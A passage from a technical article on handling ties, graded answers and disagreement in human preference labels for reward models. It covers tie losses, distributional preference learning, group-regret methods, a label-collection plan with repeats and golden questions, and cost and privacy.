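The loss is −log of the probability of whichever outcome the labeler reported, so training on a tie moves the two rewards closer together. In the crowd where 20 people prefer A and 80 are indifferent, dropping the ties made the best reward gap infinite. Keeping the ties, with these settings, gives a gap of 0.44 under Rao–Kupper and 0.81 under Davidson.

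Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation. They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence, then used an automatic quality score to select the pair with the most different scores and the pair with the most similar scores, about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the similar pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the translations worse. The tie models could use those pairs without the same loss of quality, and they kept the trained model closer to its starting point. The experiment shows that the losses work, but it doesn't show that they handle human indifference well, because no person declared any of these ties.

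A tie model does harm when ties don't mean that the responses are equally good. If labelers split evenly into two firm camps and the developer records the pair as a tie, the model is trained to treat the responses as equally good, though no labeler thinks they are. A labeler who clicks "tie" to avoid checking a medical dose also shrinks the estimated gap between responses when it should be large. Ghafouri and colleagues' argument about non-attitudes supports giving labelers with no opinion a separate option. The developer can then drop those answers and keep the ties as evidence that the gap is small.

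Graded answers give more information than ties alone. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert each grade to a number Z between 0 and 1 and use the loss

−Z × log σ(gap) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−gap)

This is label smoothing, with the labeler choosing the amount for each pair. "Slightly better" might have a Z of 0.75, which gives a best reward gap of 1.10, and "the same" has a Z of 0.5, which gives a gap of zero. In their experiments, five grades produced more accurate reward models than three, and three did better than two. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method in which each grade covers a range of reward gaps.

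Liu and colleagues suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer that response. This gives the grade a clear meaning, but labelers then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. A labeler who prefers B but knows that 75 percent of people prefer A should answer that A is slightly better. If every labeler judged the population correctly, two groups with firm, opposing preferences would give nearly identical answers, and the developer could no longer tell that the groups existed.

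### Keeping only strong preferences

Many developers throw away weak preferences. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, from "marginally better" to "significantly better," then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Qwen2's developers had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, which also removes close pairs.

This is a sensible choice for ordinary DPO, which can't use ties. The best models in Chen and colleagues' experiments were trained only on clear pairs, and removing low-confidence pairs also helped in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Strong preferences may also be more repeatable, as the small retest of personalized chatbot answers suggested.

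Dropping weak preferences removes the close pairs that show a reward model where to leave the gap between scores small, so it learns only from cases in which one response is clearly better. It also discards information about how many people prefer each response. Suppose 60 labelers find B slightly better and 40 find A significantly better. Dropping the weak preferences leaves 40 votes for A and none for B, so the minority wins. That might be the right result if the minority cares much more, but they may instead use strong words more freely.

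### Modeling several preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning for data that mix several preferences. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards where an ordinary one gives a single number. In one version, the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss when a labeler picks A over B is

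−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. A second version, called categorical, divides the reward scale into fixed values and learns a probability for each.

The spread of rewards can reveal that a dataset mixes labels that answer different questions. The researchers measured how much of the variation in reward the responses themselves explain. With the normal version, the share was 0.89 for labels about helpfulness, 0.77 for labels about harmlessness and 0.53 for both together, although nobody had told the model that the combined data answered two different questions.

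The researchers used the spread for safety, scoring each response by the first percentile of its rewards. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because labelers judging helpfulness liked it and those judging harmlessness didn't. A polite refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −3.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal.

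The researchers compared the scoring rules on the requests designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards:

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

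Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when scored by their means. The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule. The researchers tested only the reward models, so we don't know how much safer a chatbot trained on these scores would be.

Lowering the scores of responses that labelers disagree about can penalize the wrong responses if the disagreement is noise. Labelers might give scattered judgments of a long technical answer because it is hard to check. The model could then learn a wide spread of scores for that answer and rank a simpler, worse one above it. Equal noise on every response would not cause this problem, because it would lower all the scores by the same amount.

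Chidambaram and colleagues use an algorithm that sorts labelers into groups, much as the latent-class method does, but with a language model for each group. It alternates between estimating which group each labeler belongs to and training each group's model with DPO. A second algorithm then combines these models into one that minimizes the largest regret, which is the most that any group loses by not having its own best model.

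For example, suppose 60 people get a value of 1 from A and nothing from B, and the other 40 the reverse. If the model writes A a fraction x of the time, the first group's regret is 1 − x and the second's is x, so x = 0.5 minimizes the largest regret. The answer would be the same for groups of 95 and 5. This protects small groups, but it would also give a "group" of five careless labelers as much influence as the other 95 people combined. In the simulation with three personalities, the method was also much less accurate than training with the true groups, so a developer would need to check its groups before relying on them.

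*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) learns a set of reward functions without needing to identify anyone's group. The functions represent different trade-offs between conflicting preferences, and the method leaves the choice among them until later. *Hidden Consensus* points out that methods that take diversity into account during training can still choose a single response when several are acceptable.

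Personalized reward models from 2025 and 2026 avoid that choice by predicting what each user wants, and they gained roughly 3 to 5 points in the tests described earlier. But they may learn tastes that don't exist. A person who tosses a coin to choose between a short and a long reply in 20 pairs has about a 12 percent chance of picking the same length at least 14 times. The model could learn this as a preference and apply it to every later answer.

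### A plan for collecting labels

A developer can find out which treatment suits a dataset by setting aside part of the labeling budget. Suppose 200 labelers give 250 answers each, for 50,000 in total. Each person's queue could contain:

- 200 ordinary pairs
- 20 pairs drawn at random from a shared pool of 400, so that about ten people judge each one
- the same 20 pairs again, at least two weeks later and with the responses in the opposite order
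- 10 pairs with a known answer

Every pair should have one button for "about equally good" and another for "no opinion or can't judge," and the dataset should record a code for each labeler. Much of this information would be new, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the choice.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking labelers with pairs that have highly certain known answers and look like ordinary pairs. The check won't penalize a minority if careful people of every taste would agree on the answer. The paper also suggests paying a bonus to labelers who pass. This is safer than rewarding agreement with other people, which encourages labelers to guess the majority view, or agreement with their own past answers, which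 encourages them to memorize those answers.

The repeated pairs measure lasting disagreement in the way that Saravanan and colleagues' model suggests, by multiplying two answers to the same pair. A still scores 1 and B scores −1, and either of the other buttons scores 0:

persistent disagreement = average product for one labeler − average product for two different labelers

Because people can report having no preference, the calculation doesn't have to assume that they toss a fair coin.

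Developers should apply the results to whole subjects, such as coding or medical advice, since single pairs will have too few answers. A reasonable rule would be:

| Result for a subject | What to do |
|---|---|
| Labelers miss the known answers | Retrain those labelers or exclude them, then look at the results again |
| Many answers of "about equal" | Keep the ties, use a tie model and stop buying labels for similar pairs |
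| Many answers of "no opinion" | Drop those answers and ask people who know the subject |
| One person reverses about as often as two people disagree | Average the labels, and ask again with more time where a mistake would be costly |
| People disagree often but rarely reverse | Ask narrower questions to check that they read the instructions the same way, then personalize if they did |

The last case needs care where safety is involved, because some users may consistently prefer dangerous instructions. A developer can decide to withhold those instructions whatever the labels show. Averaging labels that often reverse is only a default, because repeated answers don't show whether a reversal is a mistake or a preference that changes with the situation. If reversals cluster at the end of long shifts or in one kind of conversation, recording that context would be more useful than collecting more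 labels.

### Cost and privacy

The checks take up 50 of each labeler's 250 answers, or 20 percent, although answers on the shared pairs can still go into training. If statistical error falls with the square root of the number of labels, losing a fifth of the labels would raise the error by about 12 percent. The checks are probably worth that increase for a developer who doesn't know whether to average or personalize.

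With 4,000 repeats, the developer could estimate the overall reversal rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, and the rate for each of ten subjects to within about 5 points. These estimates would be somewhat less precise if some labelers are much more consistent than others. An estimate for one labeler, based on twenty repeats, would be much less precise. A labeler who reverses 25 percent of the time could easily appear to reverse anywhere from 6 to 44 percent of the time. That is enough to separate the consistent minority labeler from the careless one in the earlier example, but not to justify ranking all the labelers and dismissing the bottom tenth.

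Labeler codes create a privacy risk because a long series of answers can reveal someone's politics, religion or health, even without a name. Developers can use random codes, store the list that links them to names separately, and delete it once repeat labeling and payments are finished. They can also publish reversal rates for each subject instead of each person's answers. They may not need to collect age, gender or race for this purpose, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that an ID number predicted people's ratings much better than demographics did. Personalization is harder to reconcile with privacy because the system has to keep using a person's history after training ends.

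### Whether better diagnosis improves the model

The evidence that knowing more about labelers improves a trained model comes from the reliability methods. RE-PO and RGPO raised benchmark scores using labeler codes and agreement between people, but neither used repeated questions to decide how to treat a label. Saravanan and colleagues used repeats and a "neither" option to choose an action, but only on synthetic labels, and they didn't train a language model. *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues in which rating scales and the handling of disagreement changed how trained models behaved. None of these experiments shows that the full plan would produce a better model.

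A direct test would give two teams the same budget. One would spend all of it on ordinary forced choices, while the other would follow the plan and use the results to choose its training method. New users would compare the two models' answers, repeating some of the comparisons. The researchers should report the results separately for people whose tastes differ from the majority's, because the average could improve even if those users got worse answers.
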